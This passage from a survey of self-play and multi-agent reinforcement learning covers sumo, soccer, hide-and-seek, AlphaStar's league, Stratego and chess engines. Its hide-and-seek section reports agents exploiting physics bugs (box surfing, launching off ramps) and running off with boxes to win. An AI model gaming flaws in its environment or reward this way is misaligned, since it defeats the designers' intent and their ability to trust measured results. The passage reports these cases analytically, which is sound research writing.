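| Latest version only | 25% | 34% |
| Latest 20% of versions | 40% | 36% |
| Latest half | 63% | 36% |
| All past versions | 35% | 50% |

The best opponent pool depends on the body as well as the rules, but training only against the latest version was the worst choice for both the ant and the humanoid. Bansal and colleagues suggest that very old opponents helped the ant because even a randomly moving ant is a threat in a small ring, whereas an untrained humanoid falls over.

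These win rates only partly measure success in sumo, because both wrestlers received −1,000 for a draw, the same as for a loss. This penalty makes the training game general-sum. A rating that counts a draw as half a win would give agents credit for an outcome they had learned to avoid.

Some of the skills carried over to a situation without opponents. Bansal and colleagues exposed a humanoid trained in sumo wrestling to simulated wind and compared it with one trained only to walk. In the weakest wind they tested, the sumo-trained humanoid stayed up for an average of 372 steps and the walking-trained one for 179. In the strongest, the averages were 123 and 95.

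Long training also made agents overfit to their usual opponents. Training three agents together and mixing their opponents produced a stronger humanoid wrestler than training one alone, but made little difference for the ant wrestler. Researchers have since trained attackers specifically to exploit this kind of overfitting.

### Tool use in hide-and-seek

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, gave agents objects to use. One to three hiders play against one to three seekers among walls, movable boxes and ramps. Players can grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it. At each step, the hiders get 1 point if all of them are out of sight and −1 otherwise, and the seekers get the opposite. The seekers cannot move for the first 40% of each episode, so the hiders have time to prepare.

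| Stage | Approximate start, in episodes | New behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Seekers chase and hiders run |
| 2 | 25 million | Hiders build forts from boxes |
| 3 | 100 million | Seekers climb in using ramps |
| 4 | 110 million | Hiders move the ramps far away and lock them |
| 5 | 380 million | Seekers ride on top of boxes to reach the forts |
| 6 | Later | Hiders lock every box before building |

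The agents received no reward for touching objects and did not use population-based training, so each new use of a tool came from pressure by the other team. This is stronger evidence than the soccer results that competition produces new behaviour, because helper rewards in soccer encouraged players to move towards the ball from the start.

The fifth stage, which the researchers called box surfing, depends on a quirk of the simulator. Agents move by applying a force to themselves, even when they are not on the ground, so a seeker standing on a box can grab it and push itself and the box along. According to Quanta Magazine, the researchers had expected forts but not box surfing. The sixth stage is a defence against box surfing, so two of the six stages exist only because of the quirk.

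Agents also found other flaws. According to the technology site Packt Hub, hiders used errors in the contact physics to remove ramps from the play area, and seekers launched themselves upwards by running a ramp into a wall at the right angle. Before the researchers added a penalty for leaving the area, hiders in rare cases took a box and ran away endlessly. Competition rewards whatever wins in the simulator, including moves that would be impossible in the real world.

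With random walls and room layouts, all six stages appeared even with one player per side. Without walls, larger teams reached four stages, but one-on-one games reached only two. Baker and colleagues also found that training stalled when each update used too little data, or when the critic received only the information available to the players.

The evidence for teamwork is weaker than the evidence for tool use. Teams of two hiders locked 25% more boxes during preparation than a lone hider, and teams of three locked 36% more. Several hiders could lock more boxes without coordinating, although Baker and colleagues call the increase a division of labour. They also observed that hiders often fetched separate boxes for the same fort, which is better evidence of teamwork.

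Hide-and-seek agents from later stages of training are not necessarily better at other tasks. Baker and colleagues retrained the agents on five new tasks and compared them with agents trained from scratch or rewarded for exploring. The hide-and-seek agents did best on three of the five. On tasks that required building with boxes, agents from the first stage, before any tool use, did about as well as those from later stages.

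### Humanoid teams

Liu, Lever and colleagues (2021), in *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football*, returned to two-a-side soccer with bodies that have 56 joint movements to control instead of three actions. The work appeared in *Science Robotics* in 2022. Training had three stages:

1. The players learned to move by imitating an hour and 45 minutes of recorded human movement.
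2. Separate agents learned four drills: following a target, dribbling, shooting and kicking to a target.
3. Populations of 16 players learned the full game, with helper rewards and a penalty for straying too far from the drill skills.

Each team now consisted of two copies of one agent, and Nash averaging replaced Elo for ranking the population and deciding which agents to copy. Pairing an agent with its own copy made it easier to credit that agent for a result, but it no longer had to cooperate with a different one.

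The full training took 80 billion steps, or six weeks. During the first day, players learned to run and get up, and both teammates crowded around the ball. By the end, exactly one teammate was near the ball more than 85% of the time. About 6% of touches were passes of at least five metres, and 40% of these passes travelled more than ten metres.

Moving the ball in a humanoid player's input initially changed its policy 40 times as much as moving its teammate did, but this ratio later fell below five. In a staged passing test, however, players kicked towards the teammate's side only 60% of the time, when 50% would mean that they ignored the teammate. The players had clearly learned to position themselves around each other, but they passed much less reliably.

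Tests that removed parts of the training showed that the humanoids relied on helper rewards and drills. Without the helper rewards, they scored some goals but could not get up after a fall. Without the drills, players in two of three runs rolled along the floor, and in the third they fell on the ball and hit it with their hands. Adding rewards for kicking towards a teammate and spreading out made the players worse overall, and the ball moved towards the goal about 30% more slowly.

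### How far competition alone goes

Competition alone did not produce competent soccer or sumo in any of these experiments. Players first needed help finding the ball, staying upright or moving like a human, and those with more complex bodies needed more help. Two helper rewards were enough for the spherical soccer players, but the humanoids also needed recorded movement and drills.

The help agents received in training does not explain their later strategies. Sumo agents that kept their helper rewards lost to those that were later rewarded only for results. The humanoids developed teamwork without being rewarded for it, and rewarding it directly did not improve their play. In hide-and-seek, the researchers supplied boxes and ramps but did not reward agents for using them. Competition seems to be good at selecting and refining strategies that agents can already stumble upon, and the design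 of the environment largely determines which strategies those are.

The effect of better opponents on behaviour is less certain in soccer than in sumo. In soccer, the evolving reward weights stayed active throughout training, so competition shaped behaviour partly by changing what each agent was rewarded for. A comparison with fixed weights shows that population-based training helps overall, but it does not separate the effect of better opponents from that of better rewards.

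### From simulation to real robots

Haarnoja, Moran and colleagues used self-play to train agents for physical soccer robots in *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023, published in *Science Robotics* in 2024). The robots are 51 centimetres tall and play one against one. In simulation, one network learned to get up and another learned to score against an opponent that fell over almost immediately. A single agent then learned to combine these skills by playing against randomly chosen earlier snapshots of itself. The researchers ran the finished agent on real robots without further training.

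As with the simulated humanoids, training without the separate skills failed. The agents either rolled on the ground or concentrated on standing and never learned to score.

Haarnoja and colleagues compared the trained controller with the robot's standard hand-written ones. With the trained controller, the robot walked 181% faster, turned 302% faster and took 63% less time to get up. Its kick was about as hard as the scripted one from a standing position and 34% harder with a run-up. These figures measure control of the body, which comes as much from the first stage of training as from self-play.

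In a test of defending, the agent's behavior depended on whether the opponent had the ball. In ten simulated trials with a motionless opponent in possession, the agent always moved between the ball and its own goal before approaching. In ten trials with the opponent away from the ball, it went straight to the ball. It received no specific reward for making this distinction, although it did have an incentive to stop the opponent from scoring.

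The skills transferred fairly well from simulation to the real robot. In a test that required the robot to get up and score within ten seconds, it succeeded 35 times out of 50 in simulation and 29 times out of 50 in reality, a difference of only about 1.3 standard errors. But the robots depended on external cameras to locate the ball and each other, and self-play was sometimes unstable. In an early two-a-side experiment, players left the ball to a closer teammate but moved less nimbly.

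Later work has focused on what robots need before they can compete well. *Learning Vision-Driven Reactive Soccer Skills for Humanoid Robots* (2025) calls reliable play using a robot's own vision an open challenge. *SkillX* (2026) trained one policy to dribble, trap and shoot on a real humanoid. In tennis, *Learning Athletic Humanoid Tennis Skills from Imperfect Human Motion Data* (2026) used matches between two copies of an agent only as a test, and left self-play training to future work. The simulated robots managed up to 25 consecutive returns, which shows reliable hitting, but a stronger competitor would try to end the rally.

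The largest public test is RoboCup, a robotics competition whose founders set the goal of having robots beat the human World Cup champions by 2050. At the 2026 event in Incheon, South Korea, two German teams played the first match with 11 humanoids on each side (Smith, 2026, *First 11 vs 11 humanoid soccer game played at RoboCup 2026*). In the league for large humanoids, Tsinghua University's team kept the title it had won in 2025. It won its earlier knockout matches 9–1, 8–0 and 5–0, then beat China Agricultural University 6–2 in the final (Chen, 2026, *清华团队卫冕机器人世界杯人形机器人足球大型组冠军*).

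Such scores are becoming easier to interpret because more teams use the same hardware. *成功卫冕！中国队夺得2026年RoboCup机器人世界杯冠军* (Liu and Wei, 2026) reports that 38 teams at RoboCup 2026, including the champions, used robots from the Chinese company Booster Robotics. When teams use the same robot, most of the difference between them must come from software, including vision, balance and team strategy. Not all of that software has to be learned. Haarnoja and colleagues note that most successful uses of reinforcement learning at RoboCup have trained only specific components, often alongside hand-designed ones. RoboCup results therefore rank complete systems and cannot show whether self-play trains better soccer players than other methods do.

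## Training experiments in StarCraft II: AlphaStar's league

An untrained agent has even less to learn from in StarCraft II than in simulated soccer. A player chooses from about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step and takes thousands of them in a typical ten-minute game, and the only feedback is the final result. DeepMind therefore trained its agent AlphaStar first on human replays and then in a league of opponents, as Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) describe in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*.

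### Why naive self-play falls short

Naive self-play rarely finds new strategies in such a long game. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of an agent that has learned to fight with ground units. Aircraft may be a better choice if the agent can control them, but its first attempts are clumsy and lose games, so training favors ground units again.

It also loses old strategies. Units counter one another much as rock, paper and scissors do, and some strategies are easier to improve than others. DeepMind's blog post *AlphaStar* (October 2019) describes the resulting vicious circle, in which the agent neglects a strategy that is slow to improve, plays it worse for lack of practice, and then has even less reason to use it. Once the strategy has disappeared from training, the agent may forget how to beat it.

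Hidden information adds to the weaknesses of pure self-play in StarCraft II, because the right counter depends on what the opponent is building out of sight. An agent that trains only against itself can often guess what its opponent is building without scouting, but the guess may be wrong against an unfamiliar opponent. Its copies also play its own race, so a Protoss agent would learn nothing about facing Terran or Zerg.

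### Starting from human games

DeepMind first trained one network per race to imitate human players, using 971,000 replays from the top 22% of the ranking. The networks usually also received z, a summary of the player's strategy that lists the first 20 buildings and units in order and records which units, buildings and upgrades appeared during the game. Further training on 16,000 wins by much stronger players raised the Protoss network's win rate against the built-in "elite" opponent from 87% to 96%. On average, the three imitation agents ranked above 84% of human players.

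Reinforcement learning then gave the networks a reward of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. A penalty discouraged action probabilities that differed from those of the imitation network. In some games, the main agents received a z from a random human game and an extra reward for following it. In others, they had no z and chose their own strategy. For build orders, the extra reward depended on the edit distance between the agent's order and the human one, which is the number of additions, removals and replacements needed to turn one into the other. If the human order was A, B, C, D and the agent left out B, the distance was 1.

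### Three kinds of agent

In ordinary self-play, every agent tries to win as often as possible. The league adds training partners called exploiters, which only have to expose a weakness in another agent and may lose to all the others.

| | Main agents | Main exploiters | League exploiters |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Number** | 3, one per race | 3, one per race | 6, two per race |
| **Opponents** | Current main agents and past players | Current main agents, or their past snapshots if these are too strong | Past players of every kind |
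| **When the league saves a copy** | Every 2 billion steps | After beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | After beating every player in the league in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps |
| **Reset to the imitation network** | Never | After every saved copy | After a quarter of saved copies |

Resets stop the exploiters from turning into more main agents. An exploiter that returns to human-like play can look for a different weakness.

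A main agent plays 35% of its games against current main agents and 50% against past players of all kinds. The other 15% are against past main exploiters and older main agents that it can no longer beat. If there are no such opponents, it uses these games for self-play.

To choose among past players, the league uses prioritised fictitious self-play. Ordinary fictitious play gives every past player an equal share, which wastes games on opponents that the learner always beats. The prioritised version picks opponent B with probability:

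P(B) = f(w_B) / Σ_C f(w_C)

Here w_B is the learner's current win rate against B, and the sum covers all candidates C. The default weighting is f(w) = (1 − w)^p, where a larger p concentrates games on the hardest opponents. An alternative, f(w) = w(1 − w), favours opponents at the learner's own level. With three past players and p = 2, the shares would be:

| Learner's win rate | Equal shares | Hardest opponents | Closest opponents |
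|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 33% | 1% | 18% |
| 50% | 33% | 28% | 50% |
| 20% | 33% | 71% | 32% |

Focusing on the hardest opponents pushes the learner to improve its worst result instead of its average. With equal shares, one exploiter among 900 players would supply one game in 900, so losing to it would barely lower the learner's average win rate. But the learner gains little from games against an opponent that always wins, so main exploiters and struggling main agents use the alternative weighting. Both weightings need only the learner's own win rates, whereas PSRO with an equilibrium mixture has to solve the whole payoff table.

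The full run lasted 44 days. Each of the 12 agents used 32 TPUs and played 16,000 games at once, and the league saved almost 900 players. The paper's reporting summary counts the three races as three independent experiments, but the agents for all three races trained in the same league, so the results don't show how much a second league would differ.

### Average strength against worst-case results

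Vinyals and colleagues tested the parts of the method in a smaller setting, with one map, Protoss only and 10 billion training steps. At the full league's speed, that is roughly two days of training. They rated the resulting agents by their games against a fixed set of test agents. They also recorded each agent's lowest win rate against any of its own past versions, averaged over training:

| Opponents during training | Elo | Lowest win rate against past versions |
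|---|---|---|
| All past versions, equal shares | 1,143 | 69% |
| All past versions, prioritised | 1,273 | 70% |
| Latest version only | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half latest version, half prioritised | 1,540 | 71% |

Naive self-play reaches nearly the same Elo as the mixed scheme, but its lowest win rate against its own earlier versions is 25 percentage points lower. It usually loses more often than it wins against at least one of them. Playing all earlier versions equally often prevents forgetting, but the agent improves too slowly. The win rates don't measure strength, since each agent plays only its own earlier versions.

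Adding exploiters improved results on a different pair of measures. One of them, relative population performance, is the expected result when two leagues face each other and each plays its equilibrium mixture of agents.

| League | Elo of main agents | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With league exploiters as well | 1,824 | 62% |

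The population score rises more, but partly because the mixture can include the exploiters themselves. The Elo column is better evidence that the exploiters improved the main agents. The size of this improvement depends on the rating scale. The paper's printed formula for its internal league ratings uses e where standard Elo uses 10. Under that formula, a 284-point lead would mean a 67% chance of winning, instead of 84%.

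### How much came from human data

Human data made a larger difference than the choice of opponents:

| Training | Elo |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without human data | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning from the imitation network | 1,020 |
| With the penalty for leaving human play | 1,400 |
| With human build orders as well | 1,540 |

The agent trained without human data was weaker than the game's built-in "very easy" opponent, which scored 418 on this scale. Reinforcement learning that started from the imitation network added only 84 points to that network's score. The total gain rose to 604 points when the penalty and the build orders kept human strategies in use.

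A longer run without human data might have done better. In Go, self-play from random moves overtook a network trained to imitate human players after about a day. But Go has only a few hundred legal moves per turn, and DeepMind thought that even a good league had almost no chance of finding successful StarCraft II strategies without prior knowledge.

Other parts of the system mattered as much as the league. During training, the network that estimates the chance of winning received information about the opponent's side of the game that the playing agent did not. In a test against fixed opponents, removing this information cut the average win rate from 82% to 22%. Doubling the limit on actions per minute lowered the Elo rating from 1,540 to 1,411, possibly because the agent spent its training on controlling units precisely instead of learning varied strategies.

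### Cycles among the exploiters

In the full league, newer main agents consistently beat older ones. Vinyals and colleagues counted rings of three players in which each beat the next in at least 70% of games. About 3 million rings included an exploiter, and only about 200 consisted entirely of main agents.

Part of this gap arises because most groups of three players include an exploiter. Nine hundred players form about 121 million groups of three. If a quarter of the players were main agents, about 1.9 million of these groups would consist only of main agents. Rings would then make up about 2.5% of the groups with exploiters and 0.01% of those without, so a large difference would remain after adjusting for the number of groups.

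The league's equilibrium mixture also favoured recent players. One main agent entered the mixture on day 20 and dropped out five days later, when newer agents had completely overtaken it. The main agents also improved against 17 held-out opponents that followed particular human strategies, such as an early attack with flying units. This improvement is better evidence of robustness than wins over old league members, although DeepMind trained the held-out opponents without exploiters and chose their strategies by hand.

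The main exploiters, by contrast, became less successful over time. Vinyals and colleagues take this as a sign that the main agents had fewer weaknesses. In *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* (2023), Huang, Wu and colleagues report the same decline in their rebuilt version of AlphaStar's league, but they suggest that the exploiters' search is to blame. After a reset, an exploiter must find a flaw in an opponent that has trained for weeks. It may fail because there is no flaw, or because 4 billion steps are too few to find one.

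### Strategies that rose and fell

In an earlier, Protoss-only league, agents at first favoured risky early attacks, according to DeepMind's January 2019 post *AlphaStar*. Some built Photon Cannons, which are defensive towers, close to the enemy base. Others rushed to produce Dark Templar, which are invisible to most units. Later agents abandoned these attacks and built more workers than usual to strengthen their economy. Some sacrificed two Oracles, a type of aircraft, to disrupt the enemy's workers.

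In the later 12-agent league, exploiters switched quickly between armies while the main agents changed more gradually. A strategy could still be dangerous after it fell out of use. Huang and colleagues point out that human players beat the final AlphaStar with cannon rushes, and attribute these losses to AlphaStar's poor scouting.

Progress also differed between races. AlphaStar's online games against people give these results, with ratings on the game's own scale:

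| AlphaStar's race | Rating after imitation | Final rating | Wins against Protoss | Wins against Terran | Wins against Zerg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 3,607 | 6,275 | 11 of 14 | 4 of 4 | 10 of 12 |
| Terran | 3,947 | 6,048 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 7 | 10 of 15 |
| Zerg | 3,544 | 5,835 | 8 of 14 | 5 of 10 | 5 of 6 |

Terran was the strongest race after imitation learning, but Protoss gained the most from the league. Ratings for individual match-ups are much less certain because they are based on few games. The Zerg agent was rated 6,500 against Zerg from six games and 5,531 against Terran from ten. The results also don't distinguish an agent's skill from any advantage its race had on the four maps.

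### Better exploiters and better scouting

*TStarBot-X* (2020) tested a smaller AlphaStar-style league with one main agent, two main exploiters and two league exploiters. The agents improved steadily, but the league's range of strategies remained narrow.

Huang and colleagues gave some exploiters a specific build order to follow until their next reset. One group used the build orders that the main agent won with most often. These exploiters started as copies of the main agent and looked for flaws in how it controlled its units. The other group used build orders that the main agent executed badly. They started from the imitation network and earned a reward for each correct item up to the first mistake, so they couldn't skip the important items and still collect rewards for the easy ones.

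To improve scouting, Huang and colleagues trained a separate network on human replays to predict the opponent's hidden units, buildings and technology. The agent received the network's internal summary as an input. Every 30 seconds, it also received a reward if its view of the opponent had improved:

r = max(H(t) − H(t_min), 0)

H is the prediction error, measured as cross-entropy, and t_min is the moment in the next 30 seconds when this error is lowest. An agent therefore gets more reward by scouting places that reveal the opponent's plans.

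They compared their method, ROA-Star, with their own rerun of AlphaStar after ten days of training on the same hardware. Each main agent played every saved player from both leagues:

| | AlphaStar rerun | ROA-Star |
|---|---|---|
| Average win rate | 70.2% | 84.1% |
| Lowest win rate | 1% | 44% |

The rerun averaged 70.2%, but one opponent beat it almost every time. This supports the suspicion that AlphaStar's exploiters had missed weaknesses, although the opponent might instead have been a much stronger player overall.

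Opponent prediction helped most against an attack with Stalkers, raising the win rate from 22% to 52%. Against three other strategies, the gains were between six and ten percentage points, which could be chance if each figure came from 100 games. Huang and colleagues trained only Protoss agents on one map and do not report repeated runs.

ROA-Star's developers also claim to have used "orders of magnitude" less computing power than AlphaStar, but their own comparison shows a smaller reduction. Each ROA-Star agent processed about a fifth as many steps per second and played about a seventh as many games at once. It used slightly more CPU cores, and training lasted 50 days, compared with 44 for AlphaStar.

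### Learning from replays alone

In *AlphaStar Unplugged*, Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues (2023) tested how well an agent can learn to play without playing any training games. They used about 1.4 million human games, again from the top 22% of players. Pure imitation copies both good and bad play, so the better methods also trained the agent to estimate the chance of winning from each position and used that estimate to improve on the human moves.

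| Agent | Elo | Lowest win rate against reference opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 1,380 | 25% |
| Imitation, then training on strong players' wins | 1,485 | 36% |
| Imitation with a learned value estimate and search | 1,578 | 50% |
| Final AlphaStar | 2,968 | 100% |

The last column is labeled "robustness" in the paper. The printed definition is one minus the lowest win rate, but the values make sense only if they are the lowest win rates themselves.

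The gap to the final AlphaStar is enormous, but its exact size means little because AlphaStar won almost every game. The comparison also favours AlphaStar, which had a separate network for each race and orders of magnitude more computing power.

Several standard methods failed completely. One form of Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, never beat the built-in "very hard" opponent. StarCraft II has so many possible actions that most never appear even in millions of replays, so the network can badly overestimate the value of moves that no human made. Winning is also a poor label for good play, because a beginner who beats another beginner still plays worse than a professional who loses to another professional.

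### Strong play without a league

A much simpler method than AlphaStar's league has since produced a top-ranked agent in Generals.io, a smaller real-time strategy game. Players expand across a grid of up to 23 by 23 squares and try to capture the enemy's base. They see only their own territory and the squares next to it, but a scoreboard shows each side's total land and army. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent only against the current version of itself, with no human games and no reward except for the result. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, the agent came first in all ten weekly rankings of a two-month trial on the public one-on-one ladder.

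Random players almost never capture a distant base, so the bases were two to six squares apart at the start of training. The distance increased as the agent improved.

For its public games, the agent used a running average of its network parameters:

θ̄ₜ = 0.999 θ̄ₜ₋₁ + 0.001 θₜ

Here θₜ is the latest version and θ̄ₜ is the average, which covers roughly the last 1,000 rounds of training. From round 4,000 onwards, the average was 65 Elo points stronger than the latest version. Straka and colleagues suggest that the average retains the ability to beat opponents that the latest version no longer plays, which would make averaging a remedy for forgetting that needs little extra compute. Averaging also smooths out the noise of individual updates, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

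This result shows that superhuman play in Generals.io doesn't require a league, but AlphaStar may still have needed one. Generals.io has no races and at most 4,761 options per turn, far fewer than StarCraft II, and Straka and colleagues did not train a league for comparison.

Researchers also still select opponents by win rate. Leenders, Lindelauf and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games*, used this method to train two agents for MicroRTS, a small research game. An ordinary agent averaged 84% against 12 test programs but won only 1% of its games against the strongest, which was not among its training opponents. A second agent, trained to follow strategic commands such as "build heavy units", averaged 92% and won 34% of its games against the strongest program.

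The second agent did about as well with one fixed set of commands per opponent as with commands chosen during the game. Leenders and colleagues conclude that the benefit came from training with varied commands, much as AlphaStar benefited from practising human build orders. They trained each agent only once and tested both on a single map.

### The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) also uses StarCraft II, but to test cooperation between agents. It consists of small battles with no economy or base building. Each allied unit is a separate agent that sees only its surroundings, and the units must work together to defeat an army controlled by the game's built-in program. Methods may share information between units during training but not during the battle.

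The original version had too little randomness. Each scenario began with the same units in nearly the same positions, so a team could memorise a sequence of actions. The SMACv2 paper, which introduced the second version, showed that policies given little more than the time step still won some scenarios. SMACv2 therefore varies the unit types and starting positions, so that agents have to respond to what they observe.

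*SMAC-Hard* (2024) argues that the default opponent program varies its play too little, so methods learn to exploit its quirks, and many now achieve nearly perfect scores. It adds opponents that mix several scripts and an option for self-play.

A SMAC score measures how well a training method produces teamwork against a given opponent. The trained teams never play each other, so their payoff table has only one column, which always ranks the teams but cannot show whether they would beat each other in a cycle.

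## Matches against people and open tournaments

People and independently built programs can use strategies that an agent never encountered in training. Human opponents also make results easier to interpret, since most people have some idea of what beating a world champion involves, while a rating of 1,540 inside AlphaStar's league means little to an outsider. But these tests are small and hard to control. Champions play few games and get tired, and the two sides rarely have the same equipment or equal knowledge of each other.

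### AlphaGo against Lee Sedol

AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international Go titles, by four games to one in Seoul in March 2016. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* reports that AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game baffled human experts. AlphaGo's policy network had put the chance of a human playing it at about one in 10,000. Lee's 78th move in the fourth game was about as improbable, and AlphaGo misjudged the position for several moves afterwards and lost. In self-play, a program rarely faces a move that its own networks give such a low probability.

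Five games are a small sample. If the players had been equally strong, AlphaGo would still have had a 19% chance of winning at least four. Results also depend on the conditions of play. In October 2015, AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in formal games but only 3–2 in faster informal ones. The best evidence that Go programs had overtaken people came later, when AlphaGo Master won 60 fast online games against leading professionals without losing any.

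### AlphaStar's view of the map and speed of play

In December 2018, DeepMind's AlphaStar beat two StarCraft II professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, 5–0 each. DeepMind announced the results in January 2019. All ten games were Protoss against Protoss on the same map, although TLO normally played Zerg. The players faced a different agent in every game, so they couldn't use one game to prepare for the next.

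Critics objected mainly to AlphaStar's view of the map and its speed. A human player sees one screen's worth of the map in detail and has to move the camera to look elsewhere, while AlphaStar received information about every visible unit at once. DeepMind replied that the agent still shifted its attention about 30 times a minute, much like a professional player.

DeepMind pointed out that AlphaStar averaged about 280 actions per minute, compared with 390 for MaNa. But an average doesn't show bursts of speed, and it includes the many redundant clicks that people make and an agent need not. In one game, AlphaStar attacked MaNa from several sides with Stalkers, pulling damaged ones out of the fight individually, and won even though MaNa had units that would normally beat Stalkers. The win therefore owed a lot to unit control that no person could match, which makes it weaker evidence of AlphaStar's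 strategic skill.

MaNa won a live rematch against a new agent that had to move a camera. He repeatedly sent a transport with a few units into its base, and the agent kept marching its whole army back to deal with them. The match doesn't show how much the camera mattered, because the new agent had trained for only seven days and MaNa had already played five games against related agents.

DeepMind changed most of the disputed conditions before entering AlphaStar in the game's online ranking later in 2019:

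| | Matches with professionals | Ranked online games |
|---|---|---|
| **Opponents** | TLO and MaNa | Players on the European server who had agreed to take part |
| **Races** | Protoss only | All three, with one agent for each |
| **View** | All visible areas at once | A camera |
| **Speed** | About 280 actions per minute on average, with much faster bursts | At most 22 actions in any five seconds |
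| **Opponent's knowledge** | Knew it was AlphaStar | Not told |
| **Result of the final agents** | 10–0 | 61 wins in 90 games |

The final agents reached Grandmaster level with all three races and ranked above 99.8% of rated players. Even with the new limits, their playing conditions differed from those of people. One AlphaStar action could select units, give an order and choose a target, which the game's own counter might record as three actions, so a burst could still register as 792 actions per minute. The agents could also select their own units anywhere on the map, while people can do this less flexibly, using preset groups.

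Because AlphaStar played anonymously, opponents could not prepare for it or learn to exploit it. A ladder opponent usually played it only once. Its percentile therefore reflects average results against strong players who were unfamiliar with it, and does not show how it would have done in a long match against one of the players in the top 0.2%.

### Ataraxos and the Stratego champion

The difference between ranking highly and being stronger than the best player is easier to see in Stratego, a board game in which each side secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag. Players learn what a piece is only when it fights. DeepMind's program DeepNash reached an all-time top-three ranking on Gravon, the largest online Stratego platform, according to Google DeepMind (2022). But Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) judged in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*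 that the best human players remained stronger.

The Stratego program Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion who had spent more than 600 weeks at the top of the rankings. It won 15, lost one and drew four. *Nature* covered the result in 2026, according to Российская газета's *Искусственный интеллект впервые обыграл человека в военную игру Stratego* (2026). That headline calls it the first time AI has beaten a human at Stratego, which DeepNash's ranking contradicts. The new achievement was a clear win over the strongest human player.

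Ataraxos learned without human games or a league. One network chooses the starting arrangement and another chooses moves, and both improve through self-play. Hidden information tends to make such training cycle through strategies, because each change in how often one side bluffs changes the other side's best reply. Sokota and colleagues damp these cycles by penalising the networks for becoming too predictable and limiting how far each update can change them. Both the penalty and the updates start large and shrink during training. If the penalty shrank too quickly, the program improved fast at first but then stopped learning and often became easy to exploit.

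A third network estimates what the opponent's hidden pieces are. Before each move, Ataraxos samples possible arrangements from this network, plays out its candidate moves in each one and shifts its choice towards the moves that do best. The network was trained only on self-play, and human players reach positions that self-play doesn't, so the developers randomly switched off parts of it during training. This is a standard way to help a network handle unfamiliar inputs.

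The match gave Niemeijer a good chance to find weaknesses. The games took place over three weeks, so he could rest and prepare between them, and he knew that Ataraxos would not adapt to him. He received $1,000 plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. Ataraxos averaged about 1.3 seconds per move, faster than a human would play, so it did not win by taking more time.

Ataraxos scored 85% (counting draws as half a win), which corresponds to an Elo lead of about 300 points. With only 20 games, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points either way. Sokota and colleagues warn that Elo fits Stratego imperfectly. Good players randomise heavily, so a direct match can be closer than results against a common opponent would suggest.

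A match against one champion tests a program against only one style of play. At the 2025 Stratego world championship, Ataraxos played 40 demonstration games against anyone who wanted to try, and won 38. In Barrage, a faster version with eight pieces a side, a program built the same way won all four of its 50-game series against three two-time world champions.

The Generals.io agent, which trained by naive self-play, has also beaten the game's two strongest human players, by 189–67 and 32–18, as Straka and colleagues report. The number of games makes a large difference to what such scores can establish:

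| Match | Result | Chance that an equal player would do at least as well |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo against Lee Sedol | 4–1 | 19% |
| AlphaStar against MaNa, first match | 5–0 | 3% |
| Generals.io agent, shorter match | 32–18 | 3% |
| Ataraxos against Niemeijer | 15–1, with 4 draws | 0.03% |
| Generals.io agent, longer match | 189–67 | Less than one in a billion |

These figures leave out draws and assume that the games are independent, which is doubtful when a person learns from one game to the next. That learning should make later games harder for a fixed agent, so the Stratego result is probably stronger evidence than its percentage suggests.

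### Chess engines after AlphaZero

People stopped being useful opponents for the best chess programs long ago, so developers test the programs against each other in tournaments. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that follows AlphaZero's design, has competed in these tournaments, though AlphaZero never did. Volunteers supplied the computing power for Leela's self-play.

Leela beat Stockfish in the final of the Top Chess Engine Championship in 2019, with 14 wins, 7 losses and 79 draws. The organisers choose the openings for the final, and the programs play each opening twice, once from each side.

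Even 100 games were barely enough to show which program was stronger. If the programs had been equally strong, Leela would have won at least 14 of the 21 decisive games about 9% of the time. Leela won again in 2020, by 17 wins to 12. These results support the conclusion from AlphaZero's matches that its method could produce a champion, but they don't show the large advantage that AlphaZero's first match seemed to show.

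Stockfish's developers then added a small neural network to its fast search, and Stockfish won the next several finals. From 2021, they trained that network largely on positions from Leela's games. The two programs still search very differently, but they are no longer fully independent and may share some mistakes. Entrants in an open tournament can gradually become less independent in this way.

Such events are also difficult to run. In *The 2025 Computer Olympiad*, Cohen-Solal and Cazenave (2026) report that technical faults made the official platform unusable. The two were asked to organise the event and built a replacement. Their own program, Athénan, won nine gold medals. Nothing suggests that their dual role changed the results, but entrants would normally prefer an organiser who isn't competing.

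### Language models in StarCraft: Brood War

Two recent benchmarks use StarCraft: Brood War, the predecessor of StarCraft II, to compare language models. In StarSkirmish, each model gets an hour to write a program that plays Protoss, and the programs then compete. In Brood War Bench, the models play the game themselves in real time.

| | StarSkirmish v0.1 | StarSkirmish v0.2 | Brood War Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
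| **Entrants** | 50 programs by language models and 12 others | 45 programs by language models | 19 systems |
| **Opponents** | Every other entrant | A fixed set of 13 programs | Every other entrant |
| **Games per pair** | 6 | 18 | 1 |
| **Games per entrant** | 366 | 234 | 18 |
| **Score** | Based on Elo | Average win rate | Win rate |

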